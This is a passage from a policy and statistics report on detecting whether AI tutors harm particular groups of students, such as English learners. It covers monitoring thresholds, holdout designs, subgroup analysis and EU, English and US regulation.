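The three thresholds add up to less than 0.04, so the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% even though the district tests the same students each time. A single test at the end of the year would trigger an alarm at an estimated loss of only 0.09 SD, so adding the earlier tests makes the monitoring slightly less sensitive.

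Schools can't plan how many times they will check the results when a dashboard updates every day. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes p-values that remain valid however often someone checks them and whenever they decide to stop. In simulations, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked results after every ten people, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false alarms, while anytime-valid p-values kept the false alarm rate below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes the method's commercial use on Adobe's A/B testing platform. The method usually needs more data to detect the same effect, so it suits data collected daily better than tests given once a term.

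Whatever the schedule, the district has to run the test on each group separately. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial of 2,000 people with one check halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of them and had no effect on the rest. Even when the harmed group lost one standard deviation, a check on the average stopped the trial less than 20% of the time. The check would have stopped the trial even less often if the other 90% had gained.

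### Thresholds and the people who act on them

Clinical trials often have an independent committee that reviews results as they arrive and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) says members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the company behind the trial and no strong prior views about the treatment. They should agree on a written charter before they see any results. The guidance also says stopping for harm usually requires less proof than stopping for benefit.

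A district could follow that last principle by setting two thresholds, the first to trigger a closer review and the second to require action. The table uses the year-end results for English learners.

| | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss that triggers it | 0.04 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Chance of triggering it if the true loss is 0.10 SD | 89% | 43% |
| Chance of triggering it if there is no effect | 20% | 1% |

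With five groups, a harmless tutor would trigger about one review a year. That seems acceptable if a review means reading some conversations, asking teachers what they have seen and checking results from other districts.

The written plan should also name a district official responsible for acting, give that person a deadline and let them switch off an update without the vendor's agreement. The official shouldn't be the person who chose the product. Small districts that lack a suitable statistician could share a committee, as related drug trials sometimes do.

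Software companies offer a different model, the guardrail metric, which a change must not make worse, whatever else it improves. Guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments, according to the company's *Confidence blog*. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* uses non-inferiority tests for guardrails. To pass, a change needs data that rule out a loss larger than a chosen limit, and failing to detect a loss isn't enough.

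With a limit of 0.10 SD, the tutor in the district would pass only if its estimated effect on English learners was above −0.02 SD. A tutor with no effect on them would pass about two-thirds of the time, or almost always with five districts. Passing is harder with several guardrails, because a harmless change with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Spotify therefore takes the number of guardrails into account when it plans experiments.

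Khan Academy also uses guardrails, but Udeshi and colleagues list only server errors and the number of conversations. These measures can show that an experiment is broken, but not that a group of students is learning less.

OpenAI is building a broader system, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). The software follows the same learners over time, shows how outcomes change across cohorts and can include exam scores from schools. It is being tested with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The announcement mentions no threshold at which anyone must act. Even with a threshold, a district would have good reason to want someone other than the vendor to read the results.

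### When nobody has the labels

A vendor can't check whether its tutor harms English learners if it doesn't know who they are. Districts often have this information, but privacy rules and parents' concerns may prevent them from sharing it.

The safest arrangement is for the district to do the analysis itself. The vendor sends a file listing each student's code, tutor version and usage. District staff match the codes to their own records, calculate the effect on each group and send back only the averages. Combining results from five districts then requires only five estimates and their standard errors, so no student's record has to leave a district. In the Medly science trials, the evaluators similarly linked usage and disadvantage data through a procedure that protected students' privacy.

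If the district lacks the labels too, it can use a proxy such as prior reading score or school. The Medly evaluators used eligibility for free school meals to identify disadvantaged pupils. But a rough proxy can hide harm. Suppose English learners lose 0.15 SD and everyone else gains 0.10 SD. The district checks the quarter of students with the lowest reading scores, which includes 80% of its English learners. English learners make up only 38% of that quarter, so its average effect is almost zero.

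Proxies also leave out students with missing records. In a study of human tutors described below, 78 of 635 students had no previous state test score because they had recently enrolled. In many districts, new arrivals are more likely than other students to be learning English.

Adam and colleagues developed a method for cases where nobody knows which group is being harmed. It predicts the loss for each person from their recorded characteristics, with a model that hasn't used that person's own result. It then gives each person a weight in the stopping test:

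weight = 1 − Φ((δ − predicted loss) / standard error)

Here δ is the smallest loss worth detecting, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. If δ is 0.05 SD and the standard error is 0.10 SD, a student with a predicted loss of 0.15 SD gets a weight of 0.84, while one with a predicted gain of the same size gets 0.02. The test therefore depends mostly on students with predicted losses. The researchers prove that this weighting makes stopping more likely when a treatment harms only some people, provided the sample is large enough. The test still requires recorded characteristics that are related to the harm.

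### Responding to an alarm

How the district should respond depends on which comparison set off the alarm. If English learners do worse with an update than with the previous version, the district can return them to the previous version within a day. If they do worse than students in ordinary lessons, the previous version may be just as harmful, so the English learners should go back to ordinary lessons until someone finds the cause.

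Withdrawing the tutor from everyone rarely makes sense if most students benefit. The FDA advises that when risks seem concentrated in a subgroup, a committee may recommend changing who is eligible instead of ending the trial. The district could also ask the vendor to change the tutor's policy for the affected group, for example by requiring more practice before students move on, or to adopt an algorithm with a minimum result for each group. The district would then have to test the change, because even a plausible remedy may not work.

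Another option is to send human help. Gurung, Gao and colleagues studied this in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, with 635 students at an American middle school who practised mathematics on the adaptive platform IXL. In autumn 2024, the students used the software alone. In spring, university students joined them by video twice a week. Students below their grade's median on the previous state test got proactive tutoring, in which each tutor looked after about four students and started the conversations. Students at or above the median had one tutor for about every ten students and had to ask for help.

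The researchers measured growth on a standardized test as a percentage of the national norm. Among the 287 students closest to the median, growth rose by 61 percentage points after the tutors arrived. In the full sample, it rose by 26 points, an increase that was not statistically significant. Near the median, the improvement was 75 points larger with proactive tutoring (p = 0.065).

The cutoff comparison is less encouraging because it showed no significant difference between the two kinds of tutoring at the median (p = 0.58). Students further below the median appeared to benefit more from proactive help, but this trend was not significant either (p = 0.25).

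The study also can't separate the tutors' effect from other changes during the year, because nobody continued with the software alone in spring. The winter test marks both the end of autumn growth and the start of spring growth, so if weaker students happened to do badly on it, their autumn growth would look too low and their spring growth too high. Results also varied a lot by grade. Average scores rose by 13 points in grade 5 but by only 3 in grade 6, and the norm for both grades was 4.

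In the full sample, the software's own records showed students with proactive tutoring about 3.1 skills behind the others on IXL in autumn and about 5.6 behind in spring. A district that monitored only the platform would have concluded that its weaker students were falling further behind, while standardized test results suggested that they were catching up.

Proactive tutoring also takes a lot of tutors' time. With two half-hour sessions a week and four students per tutor, helping all 2,160 English learners in the example would take 540 tutor-hours a week. Starting with the students who show early signs of trouble would be more realistic. If there aren't enough tutors, a lottery could decide who gets help, which would also provide a fair test of whether the help works.

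### Is it fair to withhold the tutor?

Parents may object to a holdout because, if the tutor helps, their children miss the benefit. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that assignment to Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, so with a similar tutor each holdout student would miss a gain of about that size. If a tutor instead lowered English learners' scores by 0.10 SD, each of them would lose more than a holdout student, and the harm would continue until someone noticed.

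But once a tutor has a good record, withholding it is fairly certain to reduce the holdout group's learning, while harm from using it is only a possibility. A district that withheld an effective tutor from 2,000 students every year could easily lose more learning than it protected. It should choose different students for the holdout each year, so that nobody waits twice, and shrink or end the holdout once the results for the named groups are reassuring. A major update would be a reason to start again, perhaps with the previous version as the comparison. Oversampling English learners for the holdout would improve the evidence about them, but more of them would go without the tutor, so the district would need a stronger reason to do it.

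The more basic objection that schools shouldn't experiment on children also applies to a rollout without a comparison group, which exposes children to a product with uncertain effects and makes any harm harder to find. Accelerate notes that Miami-Dade's schools have given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students when there is very little research on which tools improve learning. If a district plans to introduce a tutor anyway, using a lottery to decide who starts first adds little risk.

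Consent is harder to settle. In the study by Gurung and colleagues, only 635 of about 1,000 eligible students opted in, and families who don't return a form may differ from those who do. The Medly trials relied on headteachers' consent instead, on the grounds that the activities were routine and low-risk. That seems reasonable for comparing two ways of revising electrolysis, but would be harder to defend if the district already suspected that one option was harmful, or if families couldn't refuse.

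## Who is obliged to look for harm to subgroups?

No general rule in the European Union, England or the United States requires anyone to measure how much each group of students learns from an AI tutor once schools are using it, so a district that keeps a holdout and checks results by group does so by choice. Some rules come close to requiring this. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will require developers to monitor many tutors after sale. In England, the Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, cover what suppliers may claim. American law makes some school spending conditional on evidence.

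| Rule | Does it cover tutors? | Does it require evidence of learning? | Does it require results by subgroup after rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if they evaluate learning in order to steer it | No | No, but developers must state performance for particular groups "when appropriate" |
| Department for Education standards | Only those that use generative AI | Only to support a supplier's claims | No |
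| US federal evidence tiers | Yes, when schools buy them with certain funds | Yes, on average | No |
| US civil-rights law | Yes, through the schools that use them | No | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, judging what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes explicitly includes using the results to steer a student's learning. Most intelligent tutoring systems fit this description, since a mastery rule evaluates what a student has learned and uses the result to steer their learning.

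Language-model tutors are harder to classify. A tutor that marks an answer and picks a harder problem is evaluating learning, but a chatbot that answers questions about course materials, like Maryland's, doesn't obviously do so. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that not every AI system used in education is high-risk. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not for a system that profiles people, and a tutor that keeps an estimate of each student's knowledge almost certainly profiles students. The high-risk category also refers to educational institutions, so an app that a family buys for homework may fall outside it.

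These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to another law firm's guide, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Tutors already on the market before that date will generally come under the rules only after a significant change in their design, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Whether the rules apply to a product that changes as often as Khanmigo will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

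Developers of high-risk tutors will have to use representative data and look for biases that could affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Orrick reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This should make it easier for developers to check results by ethnicity or disability, but they will still need schools or families to supply the information.

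Developers must also tell schools, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the developer specifies. If the purpose is to estimate which skills a student knows, a developer could report prediction accuracy for each group, but a tutor can be equally accurate for all groups and still teach some much less effectively than others. If the purpose is to raise mathematics achievement, reporting accuracy alone seems inadequate. Regulators could therefore obtain much of the missing evidence without a new law by interpreting "performance" strictly for tutors.

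Schools will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, with the authority to override or stop it. A teacher can notice a student who is stuck, but a loss of 0.1 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 46th, is too small to see by watching a class. State schools must also assess, before first use, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. This is the Act's most direct requirement to consider subgroups, but it requires schools to predict harm rather than measure it.

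After selling a system, developers must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as schools use it, to check that it still complies with the Act. They could probably do this with error rates and usage logs, without comparing students who have the tutor with students who don't.

### Would a loss of 0.1 SD be a reportable incident?

Under the Act, developers must report serious incidents to a national authority. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a tutor lowered scores by 0.1 SD among students who are still learning the language of instruction, only the last category could apply.

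EU law bans ethnic discrimination in education, including practices that look neutral but put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. A loss concentrated among recent immigrants might meet that test, although a developer could argue that 0.1 SD is too small. The same loss among students with low prior scores almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because low attainment is not a protected characteristic.

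The developer also has no duty to report until it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. Establishing a link for a loss this small requires a comparison group, and even the 10% holdout in the earlier district example would detect the loss only about half the time.

A loss of 0.1 SD would therefore most likely go unreported, and a developer who never looked for it would have nothing to report. Incident reporting suits events that someone can recognize when they happen. A requirement to produce results by group fits better under the duty to monitor performance.

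### England's product standards

The Department for Education updated its standards in January 2026. They are guidance rather than law, and they cover generative AI products, including personal tutors. They don't cover older adaptive software that isn't generative, although it can misjudge students in the same ways.

The standards go further than the AI Act on evidence in one respect. Suppliers should not exaggerate the impact of their products, and should support any claim with "robust and transparent evidence". But a supplier who makes no claims about learning doesn't need to run a trial, and a claim about the average can be true even if the product harms one group.

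Developers should also test each product with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test new versions for safety before release. For products that learners use, they should have experts monitor the effects on learners' development and publish a child-development impact plan with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. That plan would be a good place to commit to reporting results separately for disadvantaged pupils or those with special educational needs, but the standards let developers choose the outcome measures.

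They are stronger on how pupils use the software. Teachers should receive data on how long each learner uses a product and how often learners rely on it to think for them. A school could use this data to find pupils who sit idle while a tutor replaces part of their lessons.

The standards also require a tutor, by default, to begin with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. The Turkish trial supports this for the average student, but results from Fischer and colleagues and from the LearnLM trial suggest that holding back help doesn't suit everyone. A single default could leave some pupils with a comparative shortfall, and suppliers aren't obliged to check which ones.

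Suppliers can also declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department to develop the standards. The table may be accurate, but a school that relies on it has only the supplier's word that the product complies.

Equality law may provide a stronger reason to look. Under the Equality Act 2010, state schools must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and nobody had to prove that it was. By the same reasoning, a school trust that bought an AI tutor without asking how it affected disabled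 pupils might be in breach, even if the tutor did not harm them.

It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends. A court would probably not expect one school to run a trial, and asking the supplier for evidence might be enough. The duty also does not directly cover several of the groups most likely to be affected, because poverty, prior attainment and first language are not protected characteristics.

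### England's plan for disadvantaged pupils

The British government wants AI tutors available to schools in England by the end of 2027 and estimates that up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year could benefit. Its April 2026 announcement, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, required bidders to meet the product standards and to show how their products would help these pupils. Eight suppliers won contracts, including Google, Pearson, Eedi and Medly. According to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, the six based in Britain receive £300,000 each.

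The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's procurement notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, acknowledges that the evidence for existing tools is limited. Each bidder needed three or four partner schools with at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10 between them. In at least three of those schools, the share of pupils eligible for free school meals had to be above the national average of 25.7%. This requirement sensibly brings more disadvantaged pupils into the pilots.

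Each supplier's pilot includes too few pupils eligible for free meals to reliably detect moderate harm to them. Suppose 30% of a supplier's 500 pupils are eligible, half of all pupils are randomly assigned to use the tutor, and a pretest explains half of the variation in scores. The smallest loss the pilot could reliably detect among those 150 eligible pupils would be about 0.32 SD. Combining all eight pilots would reduce this to about 0.11 SD, but the result would be an average across eight different products, so gains from seven tutors could mask harm from the other.

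The notice does not require a control group or separate results for disadvantaged pupils, and the suppliers themselves will report on impact at the end of the pilot. That is acceptable for research and design contracts, but it would be a poor basis for a national rollout unless an independent evaluation followed the pilot.

Critics questioned the evidence within days of the original announcement in January. The government had cited research in which one-to-one tuition accelerated learning by about five months, but the tutors were human adults. In *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026), Becky Francis, who leads the Education Endowment Foundation, said that evidence on AI tutoring "is in its infancy" and that schools should monitor its use carefully.

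Officers of the Tutors' Association, a professional body, said in Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that nothing guarantees an educator will be involved when a child uses the software, and that one teacher can't read every conversation. They want smaller tests before a national programme, partly because the programme targets disadvantaged pupils.

Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that the tutors were meant for uses such as homework support and would complement classroom teaching. That lowers the risk of absolute harm but may make use more unequal, since pupils at home have nobody to bring them back to the task. Acland-Hood promised a careful evaluation and said, "If it does not work, we will not do it". The department would still need to decide whether a tutor counts as working if it raises the average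 score but lowers the scores of pupils on free meals.

*AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 1 December 2026) reported a study in which one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The researchers warned that evidence for AI tutors was lacking despite the government's plan. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment the same day, describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

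Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a separate University of Cambridge experiment in which researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human teacher or a search engine with its AI features turned off. Students with a teacher solved the most problems over two 20-minute rounds. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group reported feeling stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with a teacher and 32% of those with the search engine. The analysis of problems solved covered only 149 students, and the sessions were too short to show what students would learn over a year.

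These findings weaken the case for expecting five months of progress from an AI tutor. They don't show that disadvantaged pupils would be worse off with one, because most of them have no human tutor for it to replace. The relevant comparison for the rollout is with the homework and school support these pupils would otherwise get.

### American evidence rules

Some American states are spending millions on virtual tutors such as Amira, which teaches reading, although most children don't use them for long enough to benefit, according to *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. Federal law attaches evidence conditions to part of the money that schools spend. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sets out four tiers:

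- The top tier requires at least one well-run randomized trial with a statistically significant improvement in a relevant outcome.
- The second accepts a strong comparison without random assignment.
- The third accepts a correlational study that adjusts for differences between students.
- The fourth needs only a rationale based on research and an effort to study the effects.

Federal funds for improving struggling schools must go to programmes in the first three tiers, while many other grants accept the fourth.

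A tutor can reach the top tier while harming a minority of students. In the earlier 80/20 example, a trial that randomly assigned 1,600 individual students would have an 80% chance of finding a significant average gain but about a 14% chance of detecting the minority's loss. The third tier has a lower standard, and even the non-randomized Goblins study might meet it.

The What Works Clearinghouse, whose reviews help schools apply the tiers, bases its ratings mainly on results for all students and treats subgroup results as supplementary. This guards against developers who search for one group that did well, but it also means a loss in one group need not affect a product's rating. The Clearinghouse's capacity is in doubt because the Department of Education cancelled many research contracts in February 2025, including some for the Clearinghouse.

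American schools already have much of the outcome data needed for monitoring. States must test students in reading and mathematics every year from grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, and publish the results by race, income, disability and English-learner status. But the published results don't show which tutor students used. A district that added this information to its own files, and chose by lottery which students started first, could estimate effects by group without giving new tests.

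### Civil rights, privacy and state law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in schools that receive federal money. A tutor that lowers English learners' scores would usually do so unintentionally, and legal protection against unintended effects is now weak. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can't sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the provisions on unequal effects from its own Title VI rules.

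The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 separately requires schools to take appropriate action to help English learners overcome language barriers. Under a test from the 1981 case *Castañeda v. Pickard*, which many courts have followed, judges consider whether a school's programme works in practice after it has had enough time to show results. Of the American rules, this probably comes closest to a duty to look at results for one group. But the test concerns programmes for overcoming language barriers, so a court might not apply it to an algebra tutor.

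Schools must also measure how each student with a disability progresses towards annual goals and report this to the parents. These reports could show that a student has stalled, but not whether the student would have learned more without the tutor.

Privacy law restricts this kind of monitoring less than vendors and schools may assume. The main federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, lets a school share records with a contractor working under its control. It also lets a school share them with researchers who are studying how to improve its teaching, if the researchers sign a written agreement. Separate rules on school meals limit who may see which children qualify for free lunches. A district can avoid most of these difficulties by doing the analysis itself and sharing only averages.

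State AI laws have so far added little. Ohio and Tennessee require school districts to adopt AI policies, but an acceptable-use policy can satisfy these laws without any evidence about learning. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required yearly impact assessments for AI used in decisions that significantly affect access to education. Choosing a student's next practice problem is probably not such a decision, although placing a student in a lower course might be. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, so the original text mainly shows what a state could require.

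### What vendors, researchers and schools do voluntarily

Most evidence about subgroups comes from researchers who chose to publish it. The Sierra Leone report included results by grade and starting score that complicated its headline finding, and Maryland's provost asked for a trial before offering a chatbot to all 40,000 students. Public registration also makes it harder for an unwelcome result to go unreported. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, a British trial scheduled for March to August 2026, is listed in a public registry.

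England has the most organised voluntary system. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in schools, is working with the government on up to 100 rapid evaluations of education technology. It will then spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials or similarly robust studies of the most promising products. Its trials routinely report a separate result for pupils eligible for free school meals.

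One recent trial of this kind tested Maths-Whizz, an adaptive tutor, in 63 primary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that pupils assigned to it made one month of additional progress on average, using it for 32 minutes a week. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) describes an efficient design in which every school used the software in some year groups and served as a control in others. This makes recruitment easier because no school has to go without the product.

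*Bridging the Gap*, a trial of Eedi planned for 2026–27 with about 236 classes and 5,900 students, will look specifically at low-income students. If it assigns whole classes, a quarter of the students are low-income, and the variation in scores matches the earlier power calculations, it could reliably detect a loss of about 0.14 SD in that group but would have little better than an even chance of detecting a loss of 0.10 SD. This is one of the better designs available, which suggests that a single voluntary trial will rarely settle whether a tutor harms a subgroup.

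Certificates usually require less. Digital Promise, for example, certifies that a product's design draws on research about learning, but a product designed this way can still fail a group of students.

Contracts could do more, because a school system has the most influence before it buys. Some American districts tie part of a tutoring provider's pay to student results. If the target is average growth, the provider has a reason to concentrate on the students whose scores are easiest to raise, so such a contract also needs a minimum result for each named group. In England, the pioneer contracts give the government ownership of the shared standard and let other companies read the programme's findings. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology could add a clause requiring suppliers to hand over version histories and usage records, so that each pupil's school can match them with exam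 results.

### Should the law require more?

A legislature could require vendors to publish results by subgroup, require an independent evaluator to produce them, or require schools and vendors to pool outcome data. The first option is the simplest, but it is also the easiest to satisfy with uninformative results. Within each subgroup, a vendor could compare regular users with everyone else, as in the studies behind the five percent problem, and publish a flattering figure. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify a fair comparison and a test that students take without the tutor.

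Independent evaluators would solve much of that problem, but they are expensive. If the Education Endowment Foundation funds all 15 of its planned trials, each will cost about £470,000, more than the £300,000 that each British pioneer receives to develop its tutor. Google could afford that for every product, but a small company could not. If a rule requiring trials left schools with only the largest vendors, some students might lose the tutor that suited them best. Requiring an independent trial only after a product reaches a certain number of students would reduce that risk.

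False alarms are another serious objection. Suppose 100 tutors with no effect on anyone each report results for five groups. With the usual two-sided 5% test, about 12 of the 500 results would show significant harm by chance, so the law should require a second test before a tutor is withdrawn. Vendors should also have to publish the confidence interval around each estimate. Otherwise, the vendors with the fewest students could most easily report no significant harm, because harm is harder to detect in small samples.

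*One-To-One Tutoring Works*, from the tutoring company Third Space Learning, objects more broadly that holding AI tutoring to a standard of perfection while accepting the status quo preserves the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others. This is a good argument against banning AI tutors until every group has its own conclusive trial, but a weaker one against measuring their effects on each group, since schools can use a tutor while they collect the evidence. The pupils the company wants to help also have the most to lose from a tutor that fails them.

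Sharing outcome data would probably do the most good for the money. A law could require vendors and large school systems to take part in the file exchange described earlier, but exclude data on any group so small that a child could be identified. Small vendors would only have to export a file, and the pooled results could reveal losses too small for any one district to detect.
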